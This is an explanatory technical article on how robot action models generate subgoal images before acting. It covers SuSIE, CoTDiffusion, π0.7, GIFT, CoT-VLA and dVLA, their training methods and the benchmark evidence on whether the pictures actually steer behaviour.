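# Predicted subgoal images in robot action models: how they work, whether they control behaviour, and whether they are plans

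## What is a predicted subgoal image, and why generate one before acting?

A predicted subgoal image is a picture that a model generates before a robot moves, to show how the scene should look a short time later. For example, a robot arm at a table with a carrot and a plate might receive the written instruction "put carrot on plate". The robot's camera photographs the table, and the model uses the photograph and the instruction to generate a picture of the same table with the gripper closed around the carrot. The software then computes motor commands to bring the real scene closer to the generated one. After the arm has moved for a while, the camera takes a new photograph and the model generates a new picture, perhaps with the carrot above the plate.

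A subgoal image shows an intermediate step in a task, whereas a goal image in the strict sense shows the finished task. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) defines a goal image as the desired scene after the manipulation. In *π0.7* (2026), a new model's announcement by the robotics company Physical Intelligence, subgoal images show the end of the sub-step that the robot is carrying out. Both kinds of image give the controller an endpoint. A generated image can instead represent a starting point, in which case it is not a subgoal. For example, *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) describes a method that edits the camera image so that a world action model, which predicts future images together with actions, treats the altered scene as the place where a skill starts.

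### The controller

A policy is the function that chooses a robot's actions based on what the robot observes. Most policies in this field come from imitation learning. A person steers the robot by remote control through a task, such as putting a carrot on a plate, while a computer records camera images and motor commands. Training then adjusts a neural network to give high probability to the command the person chose in each recorded situation. This procedure scores how well the network matches the person's commands, not whether the carrot reaches the plate.

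A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy that takes a written instruction along with the camera images. Designers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained on large collections of web images and text, and train it further on robot demonstrations. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zhong, Bai and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more broadly, as any model that generates actions from visual and linguistic input and is built on at least one large vision or language model, so its tables also include systems made of two separate networks.

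VLAs usually predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future commands, and the robot executes part of it before the software runs the network again. In *π0.7*, the technical paper behind Physical Intelligence's announcement, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) use chunks of 50 commands, of which the robot executes 15 or 25. On arms that take 50 commands per second, that is 0.3 or 0.5 seconds of movement per chunk.

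A goal-conditioned policy takes a goal as input, here a picture, and outputs actions meant to reach it. Imitation learning can produce one with very little extra work. The training program picks a frame from a recorded demonstration and a somewhat later frame from the same recording as the goal, then trains the network to output the command recorded at the earlier frame. Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) trained the controller of their system SuSIE this way in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*. When the policy is used, somebody has to supply the goal picture, but nobody can photograph the carrot on the plate until it is already there. A generative model removes this obstacle by producing the picture.

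### Two ways to generate a picture

A diffusion model produces a picture by removing noise. In training, a program adds random noise of varying strength to real pictures, and the network learns to predict that noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this until a clean image remains. SuSIE takes 50 such steps. The network can also take text and other pictures as inputs at every step. An image-editing model takes a photograph and a sentence describing a change, and produces an altered version of the photograph. Because the starting noise is random, the same table and instruction can yield different pictures, such as one with the gripper at the thick end of the carrot and another with the gripper at the tip.

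An autoregressive token model handles a picture much as a language model handles a sentence. An encoder converts the image into a grid of codes from a fixed vocabulary. The network then predicts the new picture's codes in sequence, each from the inputs and the codes before it, and a decoder converts them into pixels. In *CoT-VLA* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), an image of 256 by 256 pixels becomes a grid of 16 by 16 positions with four codes at each, or 1,024 codes in all. Motor commands can also be encoded as tokens, so a single network can produce the picture and then the actions.

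### Two steps instead of one

Write *o* for the camera image, *l* for the instruction, *a* for the action chunk and *g* for the subgoal image, and read the sign ~ as "is a random draw from". A plain VLA chooses its actions in one step:

a ~ p(a | o, l)

A system with a predicted subgoal image takes two:

g ~ p(g | o, l)
a ~ p(a | o, l, g)

Seen from outside, the two-step system is still a map from camera image and instruction to actions. Averaging over all the pictures that the first step might produce gives its overall action distribution:

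p(a | o, l) = Σ p(g | o, l) · p(a | o, l, g), summed over g

The predicted image contains no measurement of the table that the camera image lacks, because the robot has not yet grasped the carrot when the model generates it. If the second form works better than the first, the gain must come from what the image step learned from other data, or from how the split changes learning and computation.

In the second step the actions depend on *g*, but they also depend on *o* and *l*. The camera image and the instruction can therefore influence the movement by two routes:

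Through the picture: camera image + instruction → subgoal image → actions
Direct path: camera image + instruction → actions

Designs differ in how much of the direct path (the lower route) they keep. Fu and colleagues keep all of it, computing the actions from the camera image, the instruction and the subgoal image. SuSIE removes the instruction from the direct path. Its controller receives the camera image and the subgoal image but no text, so the word "carrot" can affect the movement only through the subgoal image. Ai and colleagues include subgoal images in only 25% of the training examples for π0.7, so the model has to rely on the direct path alone for the rest, and the finished model runs with or without subgoal images.

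Suppose the image step mistakenly shows the gripper closed on a spoon that lies beside the carrot. SuSIE's controller does not receive the instruction, so it cannot use it to correct the error. A network with an open direct path receives both the instruction and the picture, which now conflict, and training may not have determined which one it follows. In a recorded demonstration the later frame agrees with the instruction, so a network that relies on the words and one that relies on the picture can fit the data equally well. The equations allow a policy to follow the picture closely or to ignore it, so only an experiment can show which a given system does.

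### The designers' reasons

Every recorded demonstration already contains pictures of the scene a few seconds later, which can serve as training labels. Other intermediate steps, such as bounding boxes around objects or marked key points, often need an additional processing pipeline, as Fu and colleagues point out. Zhong and colleagues describe a program that samples short windows from an unsegmented stream of robot play and treats the last frame of each window as the goal. This supplies goal pictures for a controller without any manual work. The image generator also needs captions, because it must learn which future belongs to which instruction. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues trained the image generator on the subset of recorded segments with especially good text labels, using the frames at the end of each segment as the target.

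Another reason is that the image step can learn from video without action records. Robot demonstrations are expensive, while clips of people handling objects are plentiful. These clips contain no motor commands, so a plain VLA cannot learn actions from them directly, but they do show what a cupboard looks like after a hand has opened it. Black and colleagues argue that the image model does not need information about the robot's dynamics, which should make human video usable, and that the controller does not need to identify the objects. They could therefore use data that would have been incomplete for a single network, training the image model on about 75,000 captioned clips of human hands and the controller on 15,000 robot recordings without captions. The image model also starts from Internet pretraining, so it may be able to depict a "jumbo orange crayon" that no robot demonstration contains.

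Some direct evidence suggests that the human clips help. When Black and colleagues trained the image model on robot recordings alone, the average success rate was 0.30 on two tasks in front of an unfamiliar background and 0.80 on four tasks on an unfamiliar table. With the human clips added, the rates were 0.50 and 0.88. But this is a small set of tasks, and on one of them the version without human video did slightly better. Fu and colleagues report a larger effect, from 53.7% to 78.8%, but they compared a model with no robot pretraining to one pretrained on both robot demonstrations and human video, so it is unclear how much the video contributed.

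Subgoal images specify details that words omit, and this is the reason for generating them that bears most on control. In an example from Ai and colleagues, the instruction "open the fridge door" leaves open how the arm should grasp the handle, and the look of a neatly folded T-shirt is hard to describe in a sentence at all. Their system generates a subgoal for several cameras at once. The base camera's view specifies where the objects should end up, and the wrist cameras' views specify the position of the gripper. With these images as input, the action step comes close to inverse dynamics, the problem of inferring which movement leads from one frame to another. Ai and colleagues found that the model trained significantly faster on examples with subgoal images, so they included the images in only a quarter of the examples.

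This precision can also be a drawback, because a picture of a grasped carrot has to show one particular grasp, whether or not it matters, while an instruction can leave the grasp unspecified. Zhong and colleagues call this overspecification and warn that it can tie the controller to trivial details. They also count interpretability among the advantages of goal pictures, since a person can look at the picture and see what is wrong with it. But the picture explains the movement only as far as the movement depends on it, which is not guaranteed with the direct path open.

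### From imagined goals to visual chains of thought

Robot systems generated their own visual goals before VLAs existed. In *Visual Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Goals* (2018), Nair, Pong and colleagues used reinforcement learning, where a policy improves by trial and error against a reward. They trained a network to compress camera images into short vectors, drew random vectors from it as practice goals, and rewarded the policy for reducing the distance between the vector of the current scene and the vector of the goal. These imagined goals were used for training and did not need to be turned into images. For a real task, the user supplied a goal image. *Following Instructions by Imagining and Reaching Visual Goals* (2020) built on this framework and connected it to instructions. In the same year, according to the short history in *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via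 Counterfactual Planning*, Pertsch and colleagues generated the intermediate observations in a long visual task.

Image-editing models made such targets much easier to produce. In 2023 Black and colleagues fine-tuned one of them, InstructPix2Pix, to edit a camera image to show the progress a robot should make over the next moments. Two years later Fu and colleagues built the image step into a VLA, CoT-VLA, and called it visual chain-of-thought reasoning, after the practice of having a language model write out intermediate steps before its answer. CoTDiffusion, a 2024 system that also generates subgoal images, had already used a similar phrase, and Fu and colleagues claim the combination with a VLA as new. The analogy is loose, because a written chain of thought usually has several steps, while CoT-VLA generates one image per cycle. By April 2026 the technique had reached large generalist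 models with π0.7, whose prompt can include subgoal images as well as the current sub-step and the desired speed and quality.

### What the test suites measure

Most of the evidence on these systems comes from four test setups, and a success rate means something different in each.

LIBERO is a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each, and 50 human demonstrations per task. The Spatial suite tests spatial relations, Object tests the handling of different objects, Goal tests different objectives, and Long tests longer tasks. The score is the share of attempts that succeed. Since the models train on demonstrations from the same suites, a high score shows that a model has learned these tasks but is much weaker evidence that it can do unfamiliar ones. Models still need to follow instructions, because some LIBERO-Spatial scenes look alike at the start. When Fu and colleagues watched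 recordings of failures, they found that the baseline models sometimes carried out a different task from the one commanded.

CALVIN, also simulated, tests whether a policy can follow several instructions in a row in unfamiliar surroundings. An arm stands at a desk with a drawer, a sliding cabinet, a light switch and coloured blocks. The environment has four versions, A to D, and in the hardest setting the policy trains on A, B and C and is tested in D, where the table texture and furniture positions differ. It gets a chain of five instructions and must complete each one before moving on to the next, so errors accumulate. SuSIE completed the first instruction in 87% of chains and all five in 26%. If it had completed 87% of the instructions it reached at every step, it would have finished about 50% of chains, so the later instructions appear to be harder than the first.

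SIMPLER-Bridge is a simulated copy of a real robot setup. Policies trained on recordings of the real arm act in a rendered version of its scene. This makes it easy to run many repeatable trials, but the policies must also handle the difference between rendered and photographed images. Results from one simulator may not carry over to another. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, the image generators that rank best on CALVIN are not the best on SIMPLER-Bridge.

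The real-robot setup is Bridge-V2, a small WidowX arm with a public collection of over 60,000 recorded trajectories, about 45,000 of them with text labels. Fu and colleagues used it to test four kinds of generalisation: a cluttered table, changes in the object's position, an unfamiliar instruction, and a choice between two objects that depends on the instruction alone. Each kind had ten trials, with partial credit, so a ten-point gap between two systems can result from a single trial.

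Scores from Bridge-V2 are also hard to compare across papers. Black and colleagues report that SuSIE put a carrot on a plate in 90% of attempts, in a scene well represented in its training data. When Fu and colleagues ran the published version of SuSIE on "put carrot on plate" with variations in height, it scored 10%.

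## How does a separate image-editing model direct a robot controller?

SuSIE (Black et al., 2023) uses one network to generate the subgoal image and another to produce the motor commands. The later systems in this section change what each network receives but keep this division.

### From photo editing to subgoals

SuSIE's image model began as InstructPix2Pix, a model that edits ordinary pictures by following written instructions. Brooks, Holynski and Efros (2022, *InstructPix2Pix*) had no large collection of before-and-after pictures with instructions, so they generated one. They wrote 700 examples, each with a caption, an edit instruction and the caption after the edit, and fine-tuned the language model GPT-3 on them to produce about 454,000 more. In one example, the caption described a girl riding a horse and the instruction was "have her ride a dragon". The image generator Stable Diffusion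 turned each pair of captions into a pair of pictures, with an added technique that kept the rest of the scene similar. The researchers then trained InstructPix2Pix on these pairs, starting from Stable Diffusion's weights.

This training covers changes such as a new season or a new background, but not what a robot arm can do in the next few moments. Black and colleagues reasoned that a robot task is also an edit, because putting a carrot on a plate changes some pixels of the camera image and leaves the others alone. They fine-tuned InstructPix2Pix on captioned video, with 60% of the examples from clips of human hands and 40% from robot recordings. For each example, the training program picks a frame *o_i* from a video with caption *l*, picks a later frame *o_j* from the same video, and adjusts the model to make the later frame more probable:

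maximise the average of log p(o_j | o_i, l), where j is a uniform random draw from i + k_min, ..., i + k_max − 1

The constants k_min and k_max set how many steps ahead the target frame lies, from k_min up to but not including k_max. Black and colleagues wanted subgoals near enough for the controller to reach but far enough away to advance the task. They chose 11 and 14 for the real robot, which gives 11 to 13 steps, and 20 and 22 for the CALVIN simulator, which gives 20 or 21. Because these ranges are narrow, the model learns to depict the scene after a nearly fixed interval. A subgoal can therefore show an unremarkable moment, such as the gripper halfway to the carrot.

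The photo-editing pretraining appears to matter a great deal. When Black and colleagues trained the image network from random weights instead, its pictures were consistently poor. Some showed the wrong task, some had obvious artefacts, and some were just the unedited camera image. This evidence comes from sample pictures rather than robot trials.

### Separate weights for image and text

An editing model can fail by returning the photograph almost unchanged, or by producing a carrot on a plate on a different table. SuSIE counters both failures with classifier-free guidance, a technique that amplifies the effect of an input on the generated picture. Guidance requires a network that can predict the noise in a picture with either the input image or the text missing, so Brooks and colleagues blanked the image in 5% of the training examples, the text in another 5%, and both in a further 5%.

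During generation, the program computes several of these predictions and combines them. Write ε(o, l) for the noise that the network predicts from camera image *o* and instruction *l*, and ∅ for a blank input. The combined prediction is:

ε = ε(∅, ∅) + s_I · [ε(o, ∅) − ε(∅, ∅)] + s_T · [ε(o, l) − ε(o, ∅)]

The first bracket is the difference the camera image makes, and the second is what the instruction adds. If both weights are 1, everything cancels except ε(o, l), the ordinary prediction. SuSIE uses an image weight s_I of 2.5 and a text weight s_T of 7.5. A higher image weight keeps the picture closer to the present scene, while a higher text weight makes it follow the instruction more closely. The controller needs a picture that does both, because a plate in the wrong place is a false target and an unchanged picture gives the arm nothing to do.

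### A controller without words

SuSIE's controller learns from all 60,000 robot recordings, with or without captions. In each training example, the goal frame is 0 to 19 steps after the current one. This range extends past the image model's 13 steps because some generated subgoals take longer to reach than intended, especially in unfamiliar tasks.

The software stacks the camera image and the subgoal image into a single input for a standard image network, and a small diffusion model uses the network's output to predict four future commands. The model makes a new prediction at every step, and the robot executes the average of the last four predictions for that step. Black and colleagues found that the arm moved jerkily when they executed part of one predicted sequence of commands before sampling the next, because successive samples followed different ways of doing the task.

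With the instruction "put carrot on plate", the full loop runs as follows:

1. The camera photographs the table, and the image model generates a subgoal from the photograph and the instruction.
2. For 20 steps, the controller receives the newest photograph together with the same subgoal, and the robot executes one command per step.
3. The software discards the subgoal and goes back to the first step, until the time limit.

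This loop does not check whether the arm has reached the pictured state. On the real robot, each subgoal shows a moment 11 to 13 steps ahead but stays in use for 20, so an arm that moves at the pace of the demonstrations gets there before the subgoal is replaced. If the arm falls short, the next subgoal starts from wherever it has stopped. The image model also has no information about what the controller can do. It learns to depict states that a person reached by remote control, whether or not the controller can reach them. Black and colleagues list this as a limitation of the method and report that the controller was often the bottleneck.

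### SuSIE's results in 2023

The most direct comparison is between SuSIE and a controller of the same architecture that receives the instruction instead of the subgoal image. On CALVIN, that controller completed the first instruction in 67% of 100 chains and all five in 6%, while SuSIE completed the first in 87% and all five in 26%. Black and colleagues also tested both on the WidowX arm, along with RT-2-X and a goal-conditioned controller. RT-2-X is a VLA with 55 billion parameters, trained on over 1.1 million robot recordings, and the goal-conditioned controller received a real photograph of the finished task.

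| Scene | Controller with text | RT-2-X | Controller with real final photograph | SuSIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene (3 tasks) | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Unfamiliar background (2 tasks) | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar table (4 tasks) | 0.18 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

The text controller learned only from robot data, so its low score on the unfamiliar table may be due more to a lack of knowledge about objects than to the lack of a picture. RT-2-X, which has Internet pretraining, comes close to SuSIE's score on that table. However, RT-2-X never succeeded at the task in front of the unfamiliar background, which is to move a plastic bell pepper that is smooth, light and almost as wide as the gripper. The controller with the real photograph mostly failed at this task too, although it did not have to interpret an instruction.

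Black and colleagues conclude that nearby subgoals make the arm more precise, and the bell pepper results support this. Those results don't show that generated pictures are better than real ones, because SuSIE's pictures were also much closer in time, and the controller given the final photograph had trained on longer distances. On the task of putting an eggplant in a pot, the real photograph did better, scoring 1.0 against 0.7.

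They also tried UniPi, an earlier method that generates a whole video clip and infers the commands from adjacent frames. It almost never succeeded on the real robot, because the frames were often inconsistent with one another. But the original UniPi models were not public, so they used a smaller reimplementation, and its failure is weak evidence about video models in general.

These were strong results for 2023. *GIFT* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a paper on adding goal images to existing VLAs, lists SuSIE at 31.9% on four simulated WidowX tasks. CogACT, a VLA that uses no goal image, reaches 51.3% on the same tasks.

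### Keeping track of a longer task

SuSIE's image model has no record of what the robot has already done. This doesn't matter when the task is to put a carrot on a plate, but it does when the task is to move a block into a bowl and then return it to where it was. The table looks the same before and after the second task, so the current image is not enough to determine whether the next subgoal should show the block in the bowl.

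*GR-MG* (2024) addresses this problem by having its controller predict how much of the task is complete along with its actions. The software adds this estimate as a sentence to the image model's instruction. Unlike SuSIE's controller, GR-MG's receives the instruction as well as the goal image. *Goal Images Are Control Targets* later used GR-MG as one of two policies for comparing image generators.

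*Generate Subgoal Images before Act* (Ni, Hao and colleagues) presents CoTDiffusion, a 2024 system for instructions that mix words with pictures of objects, such as a request to sweep certain blocks into a frame without crossing a line. The system generates a sequence of keyframes, each showing the scene after one more step of the task. Because the instruction and the starting picture stay the same throughout, an image model without a measure of progress may repeat a keyframe, skip one, or go back to an earlier one. CoTDiffusion uses a separate module to track progress by comparing pictures.

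CoTDiffusion's tracking module receives the starting picture, the current keyframe and the instruction. It relates each picture to the instruction, then compares the two pictures to extract what has changed. It combines this difference with the instruction to represent which steps are complete. The diffusion model uses the result to generate the next keyframe. A small controller then receives the current camera image and the new keyframe, and outputs the movements that lead from one to the other. Like SuSIE's controller, it does not receive the instruction.

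Ni and colleagues train the tracking module in two stages. In the first, it learns to predict which regions will change between one keyframe and the next, without having to generate colours or textures. This teaches it where the next step will take place. In the second stage, the module and the diffusion model train together to generate the next keyframe from the current one and to reconstruct the current keyframe from the next. The same progress signal has to support both directions, which ties it more closely to a particular point in the sequence. The diffusion model also receives the current frame alongside the noise it starts from, which keeps objects consistent between pictures.

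On three groups of long simulated tasks, CoTDiffusion succeeded in 64.6% of attempts on average, while SuSIE, fine-tuned on the same data, succeeded in 10.0%. When Ni and colleagues split the instructions by hand and gave SuSIE one step at a time, it reached 43.0%. More than half of the gap therefore came from SuSIE's inability to work out the steps, not from the quality of its pictures. Even with this help, SuSIE did worse than VIMA, a policy that maps the instruction to actions without generating a picture, which reached 49.5%. Long tasks therefore need some way to track progress, but these results do not show that it has to involve pictures.

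The contribution of each part of the training is less clear. Without the first training stage, image quality on the rearrangement tasks clearly fell, with a standard measure of the difference between generated and real pictures rising from 11.3 to 23.1. This does not measure how often the robot succeeds.

### π0.7: words and pictures together

In π0.7, by Ai and colleagues, the controller again receives a text prompt. It has about 5 billion parameters, with 4 billion in a vision-language model that started as Gemma 3 and 860 million in a smaller network that produces the motor commands. Besides the text, the controller receives up to four camera views with several past frames each, and up to three subgoal images, one for the front camera and one for each wrist camera. The subgoal images pass through the same image encoder as the camera views, and the network that produces the motor commands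 can draw on all of these inputs.

The image generator is larger than the policy. Ai and colleagues started from BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model that can interpret, edit and generate images. Half of the parameters process features representing the content of the scene, and the other half handle fine detail and generate the new images. The generator receives three camera images and the sub-step, and produces three matching subgoal images. As in SuSIE, the software applies separate guidance to image and text.

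Ai and colleagues fine-tuned the generator on robot recordings and first-person human video, and mixed in general image-editing and video data to preserve its broader knowledge. Its target is the last frame of the current sub-step, so the interval between photograph and subgoal varies. For "open the fridge door", the picture should show the open door whether that moment is one second away or five. The captions therefore matter more than in SuSIE, because if an annotator marks the end of a sub-step too late, the generator learns the wrong endpoint. Ai and colleagues found that label timing strongly affected subgoal quality.

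The main structural difference from SuSIE is that the policy receives the text of the sub-step as well as the generated image, so the text can influence actions directly. How much the policy relies on the picture depends partly on which inputs the training examples contain. Ai and colleagues include subgoal images in a quarter of the examples and remove the sub-step text from 30% of those, so 7.5% of all examples have a picture but no sub-step text, and 17.5% have both. When the sub-step text is missing, the picture is often the best indication of what to do next, so training encourages the network to use it. The policy can also run without subgoal images, and in tests adding them helped on some tasks and made little difference on others.

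### Real and generated goals in training

SuSIE's controller trains only on real frames from recordings, but in use it receives only generated ones. Generated frames can contain faults that recorded ones do not, such as invented objects. Black and colleagues found that their controller still worked fairly well when the invented objects were in the background, and suggested that it responds mainly to the position of the gripper and the target object. An error in either of those would be more serious. GHIL-Glue, a later system, filters out faulty subgoals before they reach the controller.

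Ai and colleagues deal with the problem in training by varying how far ahead the subgoal is. When they use real frames as subgoals, 25% of the time they take the last frame of the sub-step, which is the frame the image generator learns to produce. Otherwise they pick a random frame from the next four seconds. This variety is useful because a subgoal stays in use for up to four seconds, and the arm gets closer to it during that time.

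They also run the image generator on the training data and add examples in which its pictures replace the real future frames, so the policy encounters the generator's typical faults before deployment. This should make the policy more tolerant of bad pictures, but it could also make it less responsive to pictures in general. Suppose the person in a recording grasped the carrot at its thick end, but the generated picture shows the gripper at the tip. The recorded commands still lead to the thick end, so the network does better on this example if it gives the picture less weight. The balance between the two effects depends on how many examples with generated pictures there are and how often those pictures disagree with the recording. Ai and colleagues say only that they generated a large number.

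### Adding a goal image to an existing policy

Training a model like π0.7 requires large amounts of data and computing power, and some recent work tries to make better use of existing networks. *ImageWAM* (2026) feeds the internal features of an image-editing model to a network that predicts actions, without using the edited picture as a goal. Fang and colleagues do use the picture as a goal, and add it to an already trained VLA with one pass through the training data.

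The GIFT method generates a single image of the finished task before the robot starts to move. The image stays the same throughout the attempt, so it is strictly a goal image rather than a subgoal. To produce it, the image editor receives a prompt describing two side-by-side panels, with the current scene on the left and the same scene after the task on the right, and fills in the right panel.

To feed this picture into the VLA, GIFT runs the goal image and the current camera image through the VLA's own image encoder. This gives two sets of features, F_g for the goal and F_t for the current scene. The software combines them into a new input E_t:

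E_t = Z(P_g(F_g − F_t)) + P_o(F_t)

P_g and P_o are layers that convert the features into the format the VLA expects, and Z is a layer whose weights all start at zero. When fine-tuning begins, the first term is therefore zero and the VLA behaves exactly as before. Z's weights then grow gradually, so the goal image gains influence without disrupting what the VLA has learned. Most of the VLA's other weights stay frozen. When Fang and colleagues tried cross-attention, a more common way to connect a new input, the success rate fell to almost zero.

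The subtraction also improves the success rate. The goal features F_g are the same at every step, whereas the difference between the goal and the current scene changes as the robot makes progress. On the four simulated WidowX tasks, GIFT raised CogACT's success rate from 51.3% to 67.7% with the subtraction and to 57.5% without it. On LIBERO, GIFT raised the average success rate of another VLA, OpenVLA, from 76.5% to 81.2%.

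The real-robot results are less reliable. On one task the success rate rose from 56.7% to 71.7%, but the version with GIFT had an extra round of training, so the picture may not account for the whole gain. The 71.7% figure is also odd, because it would mean 21.5 successes in the reported 30 trials.

A better test of the goal image's role is to change it while keeping the policy fixed. On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA with GIFT succeeded in 89.5% of attempts with its usual generated goal images and 89.9% with real ones. With deliberately degraded images, the success rate fell to 50.4%, which is worse than the 84.7% OpenVLA reached without any goal image. The gap between real and generated images was larger for stacking blocks, where real ones raised the success rate from 41.1% to 52.5%. So the policy responds to the goal image even though it also has the instruction.

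GIFT still needs the text instruction. When Fang and colleagues removed it and kept the goal image, fine-tuning became unstable and success fell to 0% on both tasks tested. SuSIE's controller works without text, so the failure is probably not a limit of goal images in general. CogACT learned to follow instructions long before it received a goal image, and it had little chance to learn to act from the image alone in one pass through the data with most of its weights frozen.

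## How does a single network generate the image and then the actions?

CoT-VLA, which Zhao, Fu and colleagues presented in 2025, uses a single transformer with 7 billion parameters, without a separate image editor. The transformer generates tokens for the subgoal image and then for the motor commands, all in one sequence. Words, pictures and movements must therefore all be represented as tokens, and the designers must decide which tokens can use information from which others.

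### Pictures as codes

CoT-VLA starts from VILA-U (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a model that takes in and generates both text and images. VILA-U combines the language model LLaMA-2-7B with a vision tower, a network that converts pictures into codes and back. Some earlier encoders learned only to reproduce the pixels, and language models that used their codes did badly on questions about pictures. Wu and colleagues therefore trained the tower both to rebuild each picture from its codes and to make the codes match the picture's caption. Training from random weights failed, with 5% accuracy on a standard image classification test. When they started from an encoder that could already match pictures to captions, accuracy reached 73.3%, but reconstructions were slightly worse than those of an encoder trained on pixels alone.

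The tower divides an image of 256 by 256 pixels into 16 by 16 patches and computes a feature vector *z* for each. It then approximates *z* with vectors from a codebook of 16,384 entries. A single entry would be too coarse, so the tower picks four in a row, each chosen to reduce the error that remains:

r_0 = z
k_d = the code whose vector is closest to r_(d−1)
r_d = r_(d−1) − e(k_d), for d = 1, 2, 3, 4

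Here e(k) is the vector stored under code *k*, and the sum of the four vectors approximates *z*. This method is called residual quantization. For example, with numbers instead of vectors and a codebook of 5, 2, 0.5 and −0.2, the value 7.3 would become 5 + 2 + 0.5 − 0.2.

Each code is one of 16,384 entries and takes 14 bits, so the 1,024 codes of a subgoal image take up about 1.8 kilobytes, compared with 197 kilobytes for the raw pixels. A gripper closed around a carrot may fill only a few patches of 56 bits each, which limits how precisely the codes can represent the grasp.

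The large network, which has 7 billion parameters, runs once per patch because running it once for each of the 1,024 codes would be slow. Each run outputs a vector *h*. A smaller network, the depth transformer, then predicts the patch's four codes one at a time, using *h* and the codes it has already predicted.

### Movements as tokens

Each action consists of seven numbers: three for the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for opening or closing it. For each number, Zhao and colleagues divide the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins, with one token per bin. If that range is 5 centimetres along an axis, each bin is about 0.2 millimetres wide. The bins reuse the 256 rarest text tokens, so the vocabulary does not grow. A chunk of 10 actions has 70 tokens.

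### Two losses

A training example from a robot recording contains the instruction *l*, the camera image *o*, a real frame *g\** from slightly later in the recording, and the recorded actions *a*. The image loss measures how improbable the network finds the codes of the later frame, summed over the patches *j* and the four codes of each:

L_image = −Σ_j Σ_d log p(k_jd | h_j, k_j1, ..., k_j(d−1))

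The action loss does the same for the recorded action tokens:

L_action = −log p(a | l, o, g\*)

Training minimises the sum of the two losses. Clips of people contribute only to the image loss. Zhao and colleagues take these clips from two collections of everyday hand movements, Something-Something V2 and EPIC-KITCHENS, and give each a weight of 3.45% in the training mixture. Robot recordings make up the remaining 93% or so.

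This pretraining took about 11,000 hours on A100 GPUs. It updated the language model and the depth transformer but left the vision tower unchanged. The network then trains further on demonstrations from the robot it will control.

### From instruction to executed chunk

With the instruction "put carrot on plate", one cycle runs as follows:

1. The camera photographs the table, and the vision tower converts the photograph into 256 patches with four codes each. The instruction adds a handful of text tokens.
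2. The network generates the subgoal image patch by patch. This takes 256 runs of the large network and yields 1,024 codes.
3. The network predicts all 70 action tokens together, and the software converts them into 10 actions.
4. The robot executes the 10 actions without taking a new photograph in between. The software then discards the subgoal image and goes back to the first step.

By the end of the third step, the sequence has nearly 600 positions: 256 for the photograph, 256 for the subgoal image, 70 for the actions and a few for the words. Because the subgoal image's codes are already in the sequence, the model can generate the actions without decoding the image into pixels. The decoder is needed only when a person wants to look at the image. The second step takes most of the computing time and is the main reason CoT-VLA runs about seven times slower than a model that predicts actions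 directly.

### What the action tokens can read

In a transformer, each position gathers information from other positions through attention, and a mask determines which ones it can use. CoT-VLA uses causal attention for text and images, so each position can use only itself and earlier positions. It uses full attention for actions, so each of the 70 action tokens can use all the others as well as everything before them.

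| | Instruction | Camera image | Subgoal image | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subgoal patch can read | yes | yes | up to its own position | no |
| An action token can read | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The action tokens can attend directly to the instruction and the camera image, so the attention mask does not force the network to use the subgoal image. If every demonstration approaches the carrot in the same way, the instruction and the camera image are enough to predict the next movement without the subgoal image.

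Varied demonstrations, by contrast, should make the network rely more on the picture. Suppose one person grasped the carrot at the thick end and another at the tip, starting from the same position. The photograph and the words are the same in both recordings, and only the later frame determines which movement is correct. How much the network depends on the picture should therefore vary with the training data, even when the architecture stays the same.

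The instruction can also reach the actions indirectly, through the positions of the subgoal image. The action tokens receive the features that the network has computed at those positions, which draw on the instruction as well as the image codes. The word "carrot" can therefore influence the actions even if the picture shows a spoon. This cannot happen in SuSIE, where one network passes only a finished picture to the other.

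Zhao and colleagues do not describe any way to weaken the direct path from the instruction to the actions, such as hiding the instruction from the action tokens or leaving it out of some training examples.

### Real frames in training, generated frames in use

In training, the action loss uses the real later frame, but a robot at work has only the picture the network has just generated. SuSIE has the same mismatch. It is somewhat smaller in CoT-VLA because real frames also pass through the vision tower, so real and generated pictures use the same codebook and lose detail in the same way. They can still differ in content, since a generated picture may show the wrong object or a position the arm cannot reach.

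The image step also works differently in training and in use. During training, the network predicts each patch from the correct earlier patches, but in use it relies on patches it has generated, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the image. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their images are worse than those from the best diffusion models, and using real goal images instead raised the success rate in their small test on unfamiliar tasks. Unlike π0.7's training, theirs does not mix in generated images, so the network does not learn to predict actions from images with the generator's typical faults.

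### Filling in the picture and the movement together

CoT-VLA finishes the image before it predicts any action. *dVLA* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses discrete diffusion, which doesn't need to generate tokens in a fixed order. During training, the network learns to restore randomly blanked-out tokens from the rest. To generate an output, it starts with blanks and fills them in over several steps.

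All the outputs share one vocabulary. A picture becomes 256 codes. A separate encoder compresses the action chunk into tokens by describing the movement as a sum of slow and fast oscillations and merging common patterns. The network also generates a short text that names the current sub-step. A single loss covers all three:

L = −average of (1/t) · Σ log p(x_i | tokens still visible), summed over the blanked tokens *i*

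For each example, the program draws *t*, the probability of blanking a token, at random between 0 and 1. Dividing the loss by *t* compensates for the smaller number of blanks when *t* is low. Wen and colleagues argue that separate losses for reasoning and action pull the weights in conflicting directions, and that a shared loss avoids this.

dVLA's attention mask divides the tokens into an input block (camera images, instruction and robot state) and an output block (subgoal image, text and actions). Every token can attend to its whole block, and output tokens can also attend to the input block. The actions can therefore attend directly to the camera images, as in CoT-VLA, but in dVLA the subgoal image can also attend to the actions. The paper describes the subgoal image as coming first, then the text, then the actions, but the mask does not enforce that order, so the subgoal image may show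 the result of a movement that the network has already partly generated.

Wen and colleagues report two failed attempts in simulation in which the generated pictures showed the failure. One showed an object stuck between the gripper and the edge of a box, and the other showed the arm moving the wrong way. They take this as evidence that the model has learned physical laws and can prevent unsafe actions, but they describe no mechanism that checks the picture and stops the arm. The pictures may also have matched the failures because the actions followed a bad picture, because the picture followed bad actions, or because both came from the same error in interpreting the scene.

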